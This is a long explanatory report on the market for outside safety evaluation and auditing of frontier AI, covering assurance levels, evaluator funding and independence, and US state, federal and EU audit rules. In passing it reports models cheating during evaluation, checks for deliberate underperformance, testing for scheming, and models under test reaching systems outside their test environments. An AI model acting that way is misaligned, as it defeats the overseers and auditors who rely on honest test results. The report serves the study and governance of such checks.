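# Paid safety evaluation and auditing of frontier AI: markets, professions and public provision

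## What frontier AI evaluations and audits are, and who pays for them

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Outside organisations test these models for dangerous abilities and, more recently, check whether the companies follow their own safety policies. These organisations include small nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes. Often the developer chooses and pays the organisation that evaluates it, much as a company hires the accountants who audit its books.

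The field is small and young. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employed perhaps a few hundred people full time on frontier AI. It proposes a system of private audits under public oversight, and several of its more than forty authors work for organisations that could supply such audits. Demand may soon exceed what this workforce can supply. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that six US companies will hire external auditors by 31 December.

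### Evaluation, audit and certification

A safety evaluation tests a model for abilities or tendencies relevant to serious harm. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) evaluated whether it, or models soon to follow it, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of human control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI-assisted review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of it cheating. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's own answers to a new "assurance checklist", which made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

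An audit checks a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. An auditor may run tests and may also ask who approved a release, how the company guards its model files, or which systems it uses internally and never sells. Brundage and colleagues stress this wider view because an accurate test of one product can still give a false picture of the company. For example, an auditor who tests a well-behaved public chatbot learns little about a more powerful research model that staff use with fewer restrictions.

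Certification is a formal statement that a system or company meets a standard. For example, companies in many industries pay specialist firms to certify them under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. One such firm, the cybersecurity assessor Schellman, also sells accredited AI assurance, as Fortune disclosed when it published Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article by the firm's chief executive. Accreditation means that a body overseeing evaluators has approved the firm's competence and impartiality. Readers of a certificate learn that the company met the standard, but usually little about what the assessor saw. The certificate's value therefore depends largely on the standard, and conventional security standards include little on dangers specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

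In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review the argument in its draft pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The two sides usually begin this kind of work by privately negotiating an agreement, and outsiders rarely see the terms. The evaluator then has to keep secrets. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the strict end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename.

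In this case METR criticised evidence that Anthropic presented and did not run its own tests. The reviewers read evaluation results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. Anthropic also told them how much effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) had grown from one model to the next, which mattered because the safety argument relied on the new models' continuity with older ones. METR asked for assurances about which models the report covered. It also read the small amount of text that Anthropic planned to withhold from the published report, so it could tell the public whether the cuts seemed appropriate. The review came out on 28 October 2025, and METR's *Updates*, a running list of its publications, includes reviews of several later Anthropic risk reports.

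Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk reasoning among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest level of a scale they propose. METR has been more cautious about the word. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. An audit requires "stated criteria", and although METR could look for gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, it had no agreed standard for how much sabotage risk is tolerable. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written a universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI.

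### Four levels of assurance

Two favourable audit reports can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade an audit by how much the auditor verified directly and how much they accepted from the company without checking.

At AAL-1 ("limited assurance"), a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The team queries several versions of the model, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The team might still miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out, or a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do, and it has no real defence against deliberate concealment.

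AAL-2, "moderate assurance", takes months. Auditors get a partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs and records of past incidents, and they interview staff across several departments. They repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public uses. They could then conclude that the company's evaluations are sound and that it followed its release rule for a particular launch. This is enough to catch negligence and cherry-picked results. Auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

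The upper levels deal with deception. An AAL-3 audit lasts years and gives auditors full access to every model and the right to examine any decision, so that they could state that the company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size. At this level, someone other than the company must pay the auditor. AAL-4 would add tamper-evident logs across the company's computing infrastructure, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separately chosen audit teams. Its findings should hold even if a well-resourced company used every opportunity to cheat. The proposal takes this standard from arms-control verification and suggests that the United States and China might one day need it. In January 2026 it described AAL-4 as infeasible and AAL-3 as very difficult at the least.

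Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year.

They place the most thorough current practice at AAL-1 because evaluators had limited access and little time. As of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with early access rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes had only days. In the deepest engagements the authors knew of, evaluators queried the model, read some internal documents and some of the model's reasoning, tested versions without the usual refusals, conducted one staff interview, and received private statements from the company about specific facts. Almost all of this work covered a single model at one point in time. The authors concede that auditors in some other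 industries would not call it an audit.

METR has since studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with non-public information about how the companies use them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In September 2026, frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An outside evaluator with this sort of sustained access is called an embedded evaluator. Apollo is a company that tests whether models scheme, which means covertly working against their developers in pursuit of goals nobody intended.

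Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, a practice that Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises. On 16 November, Apollo announced a pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and follow models through training and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). This would be a large change and would meet parts of AAL-2. But the pilot covers only the danger of models subverting human control over themselves or their successors, whereas an AAL-2 audit also covers security and the AI company's wider decision-making. Apollo has not yet published findings from the pilot.

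### Who does the work, who chooses and who pays

A city health inspector works for the city, visits a restaurant because the city decided to inspect it, and draws a public salary. In frontier AI, different parties often conduct an evaluation, decide that it will happen and pay for it, and the word "independent" tends to obscure these distinctions. Independence properly means freedom from financial, personal and operational ties that could sway a finding.

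The most obvious tie between evaluators and developers is money. Auditors in other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that a specialist in frontier AI would struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few frontier developers to work for. Personal ties are also common, since many of the people qualified to do the work hold shares in the companies. Operational ties get less attention. An evaluator needs access to the developer's models, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model.

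METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to their models. Its listed donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it also lists a small contract with the European AI Office. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It uses large amounts of free model access from the developers it assesses, and it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

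Apollo, by contrast, generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, and refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It has outside investors, some philanthropic support and a separate arm that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. That arm is looking first for customers at the frontier of building or using such agents, so Apollo could evaluate a developer that is also a prospective buyer of its software.

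Government institutes charge developers no fee. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its US counterpart has far less. They say private bodies generally rely on a combination of philanthropy and developer payments, but this general description doesn't show how much of each a given nonprofit receives.

| Body | Who does the work | Who chooses | Who pays |
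|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit; tests AI agents and reviews risk reports | METR and the developer, by agreement | Donors and some public money; developers give free model access |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation; tests for scheming | Developer, by agreement with Apollo | Developer fees; investors; some philanthropy |
| Transluce | Nonprofit; examines the inside of models | Developer controls non-public access | General pattern for nonprofits: philanthropy, developer payments or both |
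| SecureBio | Nonprofit; assesses biological risks | Developer controls non-public access | General pattern for nonprofits: philanthropy, developer payments or both |
| Gray Swan | Commercial company; attacks safeguards to test them | Customer | Customers and investors |
| Accenture | Commercial professional-services firm | Client | Client |
| Schellman | Commercial assessor; sells accredited assurance | Client | Client |
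| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Government sets priorities; developer agrees to access | UK taxpayers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government | Government sets priorities; developer agrees to access | US taxpayers |

In every row, the developer has some say over which evaluators get access. Public money or donations can free an evaluator from the fear of losing a fee, but the fear of losing access remains unless someone other than the developer controls access too.

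### Audit quality and the readers who depend on it

In accounting, DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market-assessed probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring audit quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The probability is the chance of detecting a problem multiplied by the chance of reporting it once detected. An evaluator who detects 80% of serious problems and reports half of those scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while a less skilled one who detects 60% and reports 90% of those scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

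Expertise, time and access mostly raise the chance of detecting a problem, while independence mostly raises the chance of reporting it. Independence can also affect detection, since an evaluator who fears what they might find may search less hard. The definition fits AI somewhat less well than accounting, because an accountant can usually point to the rule that a client broke, but an AI evaluator often has to argue that a finding is a problem at all.

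DeAngelo's phrase about the market's judgement matters here because the market has little evidence to judge by. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. After a car repair, for example, the driver knows that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Safety evaluation is also a credence good, at least when the result is favourable. A developer can usually reproduce a reported flaw, but an all-clear is much harder to check, since it might mean that the model is safe or that the evaluator did not look hard enough. Brundage and colleagues observe that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Later events may not show whether the evaluation was sound either, because severe failures are rare and the developer may have changed the system several times before one occurs.

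If clients cannot tell thorough evaluations and audits from superficial ones, the superficial ones win on price. A commercial auditor makes this complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The auditor has a business interest in rules that keep out cheaper rivals, though the economic argument does not depend on who makes it.

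Others besides the developer rely on the result, and they know less about the model. The developer's engineers can use an evaluator's findings directly. For example, the UK and US institutes have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. A hospital or bank choosing an AI system lacks the engineers' knowledge of the model. Insurers need audited information to price AI risks, and some exclude those risks from their policies entirely because they lack good data. Regulators may use an audit as evidence that a company obeys the law, and investors may use it to decide whether the company is a sound investment.

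The public relies on evaluations too, mostly without reading them. Financial auditors have long struggled with the "expectations gap", in which people take a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud although the auditor has promised much less. AI audits could easily widen that gap. Under the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, a company's board and executives would receive the full report, while outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version.

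## Laws and agreements that require outside evaluators

Until recently, frontier developers mostly used outside evaluators voluntarily. In 2026, governments began to ask for outside evaluation. Illinois passed the first US law that requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, and six companies promised the White House to each hire one by the end of December. California, Connecticut and Virginia took steps towards registering, approving or licensing the firms that might do this work. The European Union had already included outside evaluation in a voluntary code in 2025. Under these measures, the developer mostly chooses and pays its own evaluator.

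### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it.

The accord consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. Third, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls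 are working. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved. The language on hacking followed a run of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

The accord creates no legal duty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, not the commission. According to the accord, its measures might eventually become law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters it was a start. The signatories also agreed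 to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies may end up writing many of the standards they are audited against.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed some:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
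| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards for the controls it is supposed to assess. In January an auditor may be able to comment on a company's plans but will have little evidence of how well they work. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

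It is also unclear what the companies are hiring an auditor to do. In September the job was to assess whether controls work. Under the White House statement in December, the companies were to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan's list of the deadlines mentions monitoring only for the internal team. If the auditor is also meant to monitor safety, it would need people able to test the models and continuing access to them. A firm experienced in reviewing corporate controls could assess whether controls work but be quite unsuited to monitoring models.

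The auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and neither Mascellino nor Duball mentions any duty to publish them. A company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor's findings risks embarrassment and political displeasure.

### Illinois: an annual audit by law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, SB 315, in early July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York already imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to add a yearly independent audit. The details below come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that precedes final passage.

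The duty falls on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. They must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The enacted version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, keeps the revenue threshold and still requires developers to have a published safety framework from 1 January 2028. Audits begin on that date or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later.

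The auditor mainly checks the framework, in which the developer explains how it handles ten subjects, such as securing model weights, responding to incidents and managing the risks of models used only internally. The concern is "catastrophic risk". Under the act, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes property damage above $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

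The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. If a company set its threshold for cyberattacks so high that no current model came near it, an auditor could correctly find that the company had applied the threshold as written and give it a clean report. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe any material deviation from the act's requirements, but need not test a model or give an opinion on whether the thresholds are sensible. A weaker rule covers outside testing. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise "the extent to which" third-party evaluators took part, and it could truthfully answer that none did.

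The developer hires the auditor and may pay for the work, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results.

Under these restrictions, an auditor that owns shares in OpenAI could not audit OpenAI, and a bonus for a favourable report would be illegal. However, the act does not define "financial interest". An ordinary fee is presumably acceptable, since the act expressly permits payment. The audit provisions do not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, so an evaluator that earned 90% of its revenue from a single developer might comply, although auditors in other fields would usually treat a much smaller share as a threat to independence. The act also leaves unclear whether free model access, which METR receives, would count as a financial interest. The auditor's report must name the staff involved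 and describe their conflicts of interest, but the act does not say which conflicts should disqualify someone.

The audit provisions also allow the developer to replace its auditor every year. A company unhappy with one report could look for a more sympathetic firm before the next, a practice known as auditor shopping.

The act requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The term "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from accountancy, where it refers to an established body of rules, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet. A large accounting firm that had contracted with a few specialists would probably pass the competence test. The audit provisions do not require anyone to approve auditors in advance, so the company being audited is the first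 to judge whether its auditor is competent.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are understandable for model weights and security plans, but they make it harder for an auditor to keep the evidence behind a critical finding that the developer might later dispute.

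Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and material whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. Officials who request the report also receive a redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests. The drafters evidently expected officials to have some unredacted reports, but the audit provisions do not explain how officials would get them.

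Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). These maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and they would be negligible for the largest developers. Bad publicity from a critical audit would probably cost a developer more. But a report documenting that a developer broke its own framework would give the attorney general ready-made evidence of a violation, which gives developers another reason to prefer lenient auditors.

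A developer can also comply with the Illinois law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. Any such document must require independent audits and incident reporting. The accord, as Mascellino and Duball describe it, has no incident-reporting rule, so it would probably not qualify.

### California: what happened to SB 813

Sources disagree on whether California's SB 813 became law and on what it contains. AI Frontiers' August 2026 essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed this session. The version it describes would have shielded a developer from tort liability (lawsuits over harm) if the developer met standards set by a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, dated 28 October,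 lists SB 813 among the laws enacted this year. It describes a much milder version, in which the state's Government Operations Agency convenes working groups of interested parties to establish standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies approved to verify AI developers.

The liability shield probably failed and lawmakers then passed a weaker bill under the same number, which would make both accounts right about different texts. In even-numbered years, California's legislature sits until the end of August and the governor has until the end of September to sign bills, so an August essay could easily have missed the outcome. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose experts testified at hearings on the California measures, has an interest in presenting them as progress, but it would also probably know whether they passed. This is an inference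 from two secondary accounts, neither of which traces the amendments.

On this reading, SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor and gives no legal protection to those that do. The Coalition reports that SB 813's companion, AB 1405, creates an AI Auditor Registry in California and prohibits anyone who has not registered from offering or conducting an AI audit. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to use auditors but has no registry.

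Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. If the state's ban on unregistered auditors covers work done for companies there, an auditor hired to satisfy the Illinois law or the accord may also have to register in California. The registry would then be the closest thing the United States has to an entry requirement for the AI auditing profession. Its value would depend on what California requires of applicants, which could range from giving their names to passing a test of competence. The Coalition's summary mentions no such test and no rule on conflicts of interest.

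### Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

Connecticut has gone furthest with IVOs, according to AI Frontiers. The state's omnibus AI law, enacted in spring 2026, sets up a multi-year pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. The law encourages companies to seek certification from an IVO, which would help them defend themselves in court but would not shield them from liability entirely. If the department approves five IVOs, a developer that expects a tough evaluation from one can try four others. Approving only one or two would limit that choice, but it would also give the IVOs less reason to compete on quality or price.

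Virginia's HB 797 only commissions a study, so for now it creates no demand for evaluation. It directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to investigate and recommend legislation for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) under a new or existing agency. The Transparency Coalition expects that lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027.

In July 2026, members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs. According to AI Frontiers, the IVOs would audit developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer receives the audit report and passes on a redacted copy. An auditor that reports directly to the government is less exposed to pressure from a client to soften a finding, although the client could still decline to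 hire it again.

The bill looks unlikely to pass. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technical progress has made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete.

An AI Frontiers essay objects to all independent verification organisation (IVO) measures because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Supporters of IVOs believe that private verifiers can keep standards current because they are closer to the technology than any government agency and have to compete with each other.

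### The European Union's code of practice

The European Commission published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

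Illinois requires an audit of the company, whereas signatories to the code commit to having independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill in evaluating models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The signatory appoints them, and the code does not provide for anyone else to pay them.

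A developer can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint a qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is a practical response to the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers an incentive to offer low fees or poor access, which make qualified evaluators less likely to accept the work.

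The developer reports to the Commission's AI Office, explaining why it chose its evaluator or had none, and includes any available evaluator reports. The public sees at most a summary of the developer's own report on the model. Companies that breach the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than the Illinois penalties.

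The table below compares the measures. A dash marks a point on which neither AI Frontiers nor the Transparency Coalition reports a rule.

| Measure | Who must undergo evaluation | Who selects and pays | What independence means | What becomes public | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Company hires; no other payer named | "Independent", with no definition | No reported duty to publish | No legal penalty |
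| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developer | No financial interest either way; no results-based pay | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must register | – | – | – | Unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct audits |
| Connecticut pilot | Companies that want certification | Typically the developer | State approves up to five IVOs | – | Company lacks the certificate's help in court |
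| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet; a study | – | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Largest frontier developers | Typically the developer | Government licenses IVOs | – | – |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Developer appoints; no other payer named | External evaluator, with set qualifications | Summary of the developer's report, where necessary | Fines under the AI Act |

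### Who qualifies, and who handles conflicts

The accord has the nearest deadline and the fewest rules. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, observes that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The accord's reported terms confirm these omissions. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover METR, a cybersecurity assessor or one of the large accounting firms, which would do very different work. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

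Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and later assesses them, and so reviews its own work. The accord's reported terms do not prevent this, and the Illinois restrictions may not either, since a past consulting fee is not obviously a "financial interest" in the client. Apollo sells monitoring software, so its independence could also be questioned if it audited a developer that had bought that software. The Illinois act would require Apollo to describe how it manages conflicts, but the accord's reported terms would not.

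It is also unclear what an auditor should do after finding something alarming. Under the Illinois audit provisions, the auditor writes a report and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The provisions do not require the auditor to warn officials directly, even about an urgent danger. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 72 hours in most cases, but an auditor might find a serious weakness before it has caused one. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the reported terms include no other body the auditor can go to if the committee does nothing.

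The audits Illinois requires do not begin until 2028, so regulators and professional bodies have time to decide how to define competence and independence. The six signatories of the accord had four weeks from the December meeting to choose their auditors.

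## The case for a licensed market of private regulators

The Illinois act and the White House accord let a developer hire almost any evaluator. In a licensed market, the developer would still choose and pay its evaluator, but it could choose only from firms that the government has licensed and whose licences it can revoke. The idea comes from Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, who sketched it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, was advising OpenAI when they published the 2023 paper, so both had ties to companies that such a market would regulate.

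### Why neither government nor industry can regulate alone

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI. A legislature can easily demand "human oversight" of an AI system, as the draft EU AI Act did, but it is much harder to say who should oversee what, and when. Intuitive answers may also be wrong. In one early experiment, people were more inclined to trust a model's faulty recommendation when they could see how the model worked. Governments therefore tend to leave the details to private standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

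Private standards bodies such as ISO have no democratic mandate, and most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will use the standards. The lack of a mandate mattered little when the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, because everyone agreed that the goal was to prevent explosions. But in 2021 ISO published a document on bias in AI that lists statistical measures of unfairness, and people disagree about what is unfair. Societies normally settle such disagreements through legislatures and courts.

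For frontier AI, the comparable question is how much risk of catastrophe the public should accept in exchange for faster progress. The Illinois act leaves much of this decision to developers. Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the acceptable level of risk and let private firms work out how to meet it.

### How the market would work

The government first sets the outcomes it wants. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. It then licenses private regulators, either companies or nonprofits, that can show their methods achieve these outcomes. Every developer must buy regulation from one of them, but may choose which one and switch.

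Unlike an auditor under the Illinois act, a private regulator also writes the detailed rules. Its contract with the developer and its authorisation from the government together allow it to demand data, require changes and impose fines.

The government measures each private regulator's results. In banking, for example, it could audit random transactions at the regulator's clients to see how much money laundering got through. If the clients did badly, the government could attach conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

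The main reason to use a market is to attract investment. Clark and Hadfield point out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. They expect regulating AI to require advanced technology, probably including AI, and doubt that public agencies can develop it. A licensed market would let people who understand the models make money by regulating them. For example, they suggest that OpenAI's safety team could become a start-up that sells regulation to the whole industry.

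One worry is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, because every licensee must achieve the outcomes that the government has set. This reply holds only if the government can tell which licensees achieve those outcomes. If it can't, a regulator can cut its own costs and its clients' costs by doing worse work.

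### An example: attacks on drones

Clark and Hadfield illustrate the scheme with commercial drones. Image-recognition models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small, carefully chosen changes to the model's input. In a well-known example, a model correctly classified a picture of a panda, but after such changes it classified the picture as a gibbon with near-certain confidence, although the two versions looked the same to a person. A similar attack on a drone might interfere with where it flies.

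A national or local government agency would first decide how to measure safety, perhaps by the frequency of successful attacks on drones in use. Private regulators would then apply for licences. If Los Angeles licensed one, San Francisco could accept that licence or require its own. Companies that sell or fly drones would have to use models that a licensed regulator oversees.

The regulator might help its clients train their models to resist attacks, or use formal verification, a mathematical proof that small changes to the input cannot alter the model's answer. It could keep its collection of test attacks secret so that clients could not prepare for them. Training a model to resist attacks is expensive and can make the drone worse at its job, so a regulator that met the government's standard at lower expense or with less loss of performance would win clients.

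The government would collect data from all the regulators and could itself try to attack the drones. When a company switched regulators, its old regulator would have to hand over the test sets and results, which would make switching easier.

One problem with this design is that a regulator that helps train a model and then tests it is reviewing its own work, the conflict that Desai describes in AI assurance. But the example shows the market at its best, because officials can measure the outcome. Attacks could be common enough to count, and the government can stage more as needed.

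### Catastrophes leave little to count

Catastrophes are so rare that a decade without one would give the government almost no evidence about which licensee was better. Suppose that one licensee's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 0.1% chance. Although the first group is ten times as dangerous, it still has about a 90% chance of a clean record over ten years, against 99% for the second.

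Proponents have suggested several substitutes. Hadfield and Clark would let governments use principles where they lack numbers, and would have officials test licensees' procedures directly. *Both eyes open*, a study of their scheme by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), recommends estimating how often each private regulator detects unsafe practices. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, a more recent statement of the case by Hadfield and Freedman, proposes licensing IVOs that submit plans showing their methods are independent, credible and adequate to the risk. The government could revoke a licence if the plan proved misleading or if changes in the technology made the methods inadequate.

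All these replies require the government to judge the licensees' methods, which takes much of the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to make unnecessary. This may still be easier than regulating developers directly, because checking a test is often easier than inventing one. For example, officials could give every licensee a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour and see which licensees find it. This would measure whether a licensee can detect a problem, but not whether it would report one in a paying client's model.

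### Legal protection as a reason to buy

Hadfield and Clark would require developers to use a private regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make participation voluntary and give participating developers a liability shield. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs).

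Under his proposal, a government commission licenses private bodies that publish safety and security standards. Developers can ask one of these bodies to certify them, and the body then audits them every year. A certified developer is immune from tort claims when someone else misuses its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body can withdraw this immunity if the developer breaks its standards, and the commission periodically audits the private bodies.

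Ball's commission would mainly check whether an applicant is technically able to certify developers. It would have no broad power to make rules, so the private bodies would decide much of what counts as safe. This makes the scheme quicker to set up but gives it less of the democratic mandate that Hadfield and Clark want.

Ball's case for the shield begins with the failings of lawsuits. Only about half of the money US defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under a federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Claimants have a reason to sue whoever has the most money, which will often be the frontier developer, even when someone else was more to blame. Judges and juries who know little about AI would also set the first standards for it, one case at a time. Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity, whose providers are largely immune when customers use them to commit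 crimes.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because an AI developer can do much more than a power company to prevent misuse. Ball himself says that only the developer could take primary responsibility for jobs such as monitoring for illicit requests and resisting attempts to bypass safeguards. He would use certification rather than the threat of a lawsuit to make developers do these jobs well.

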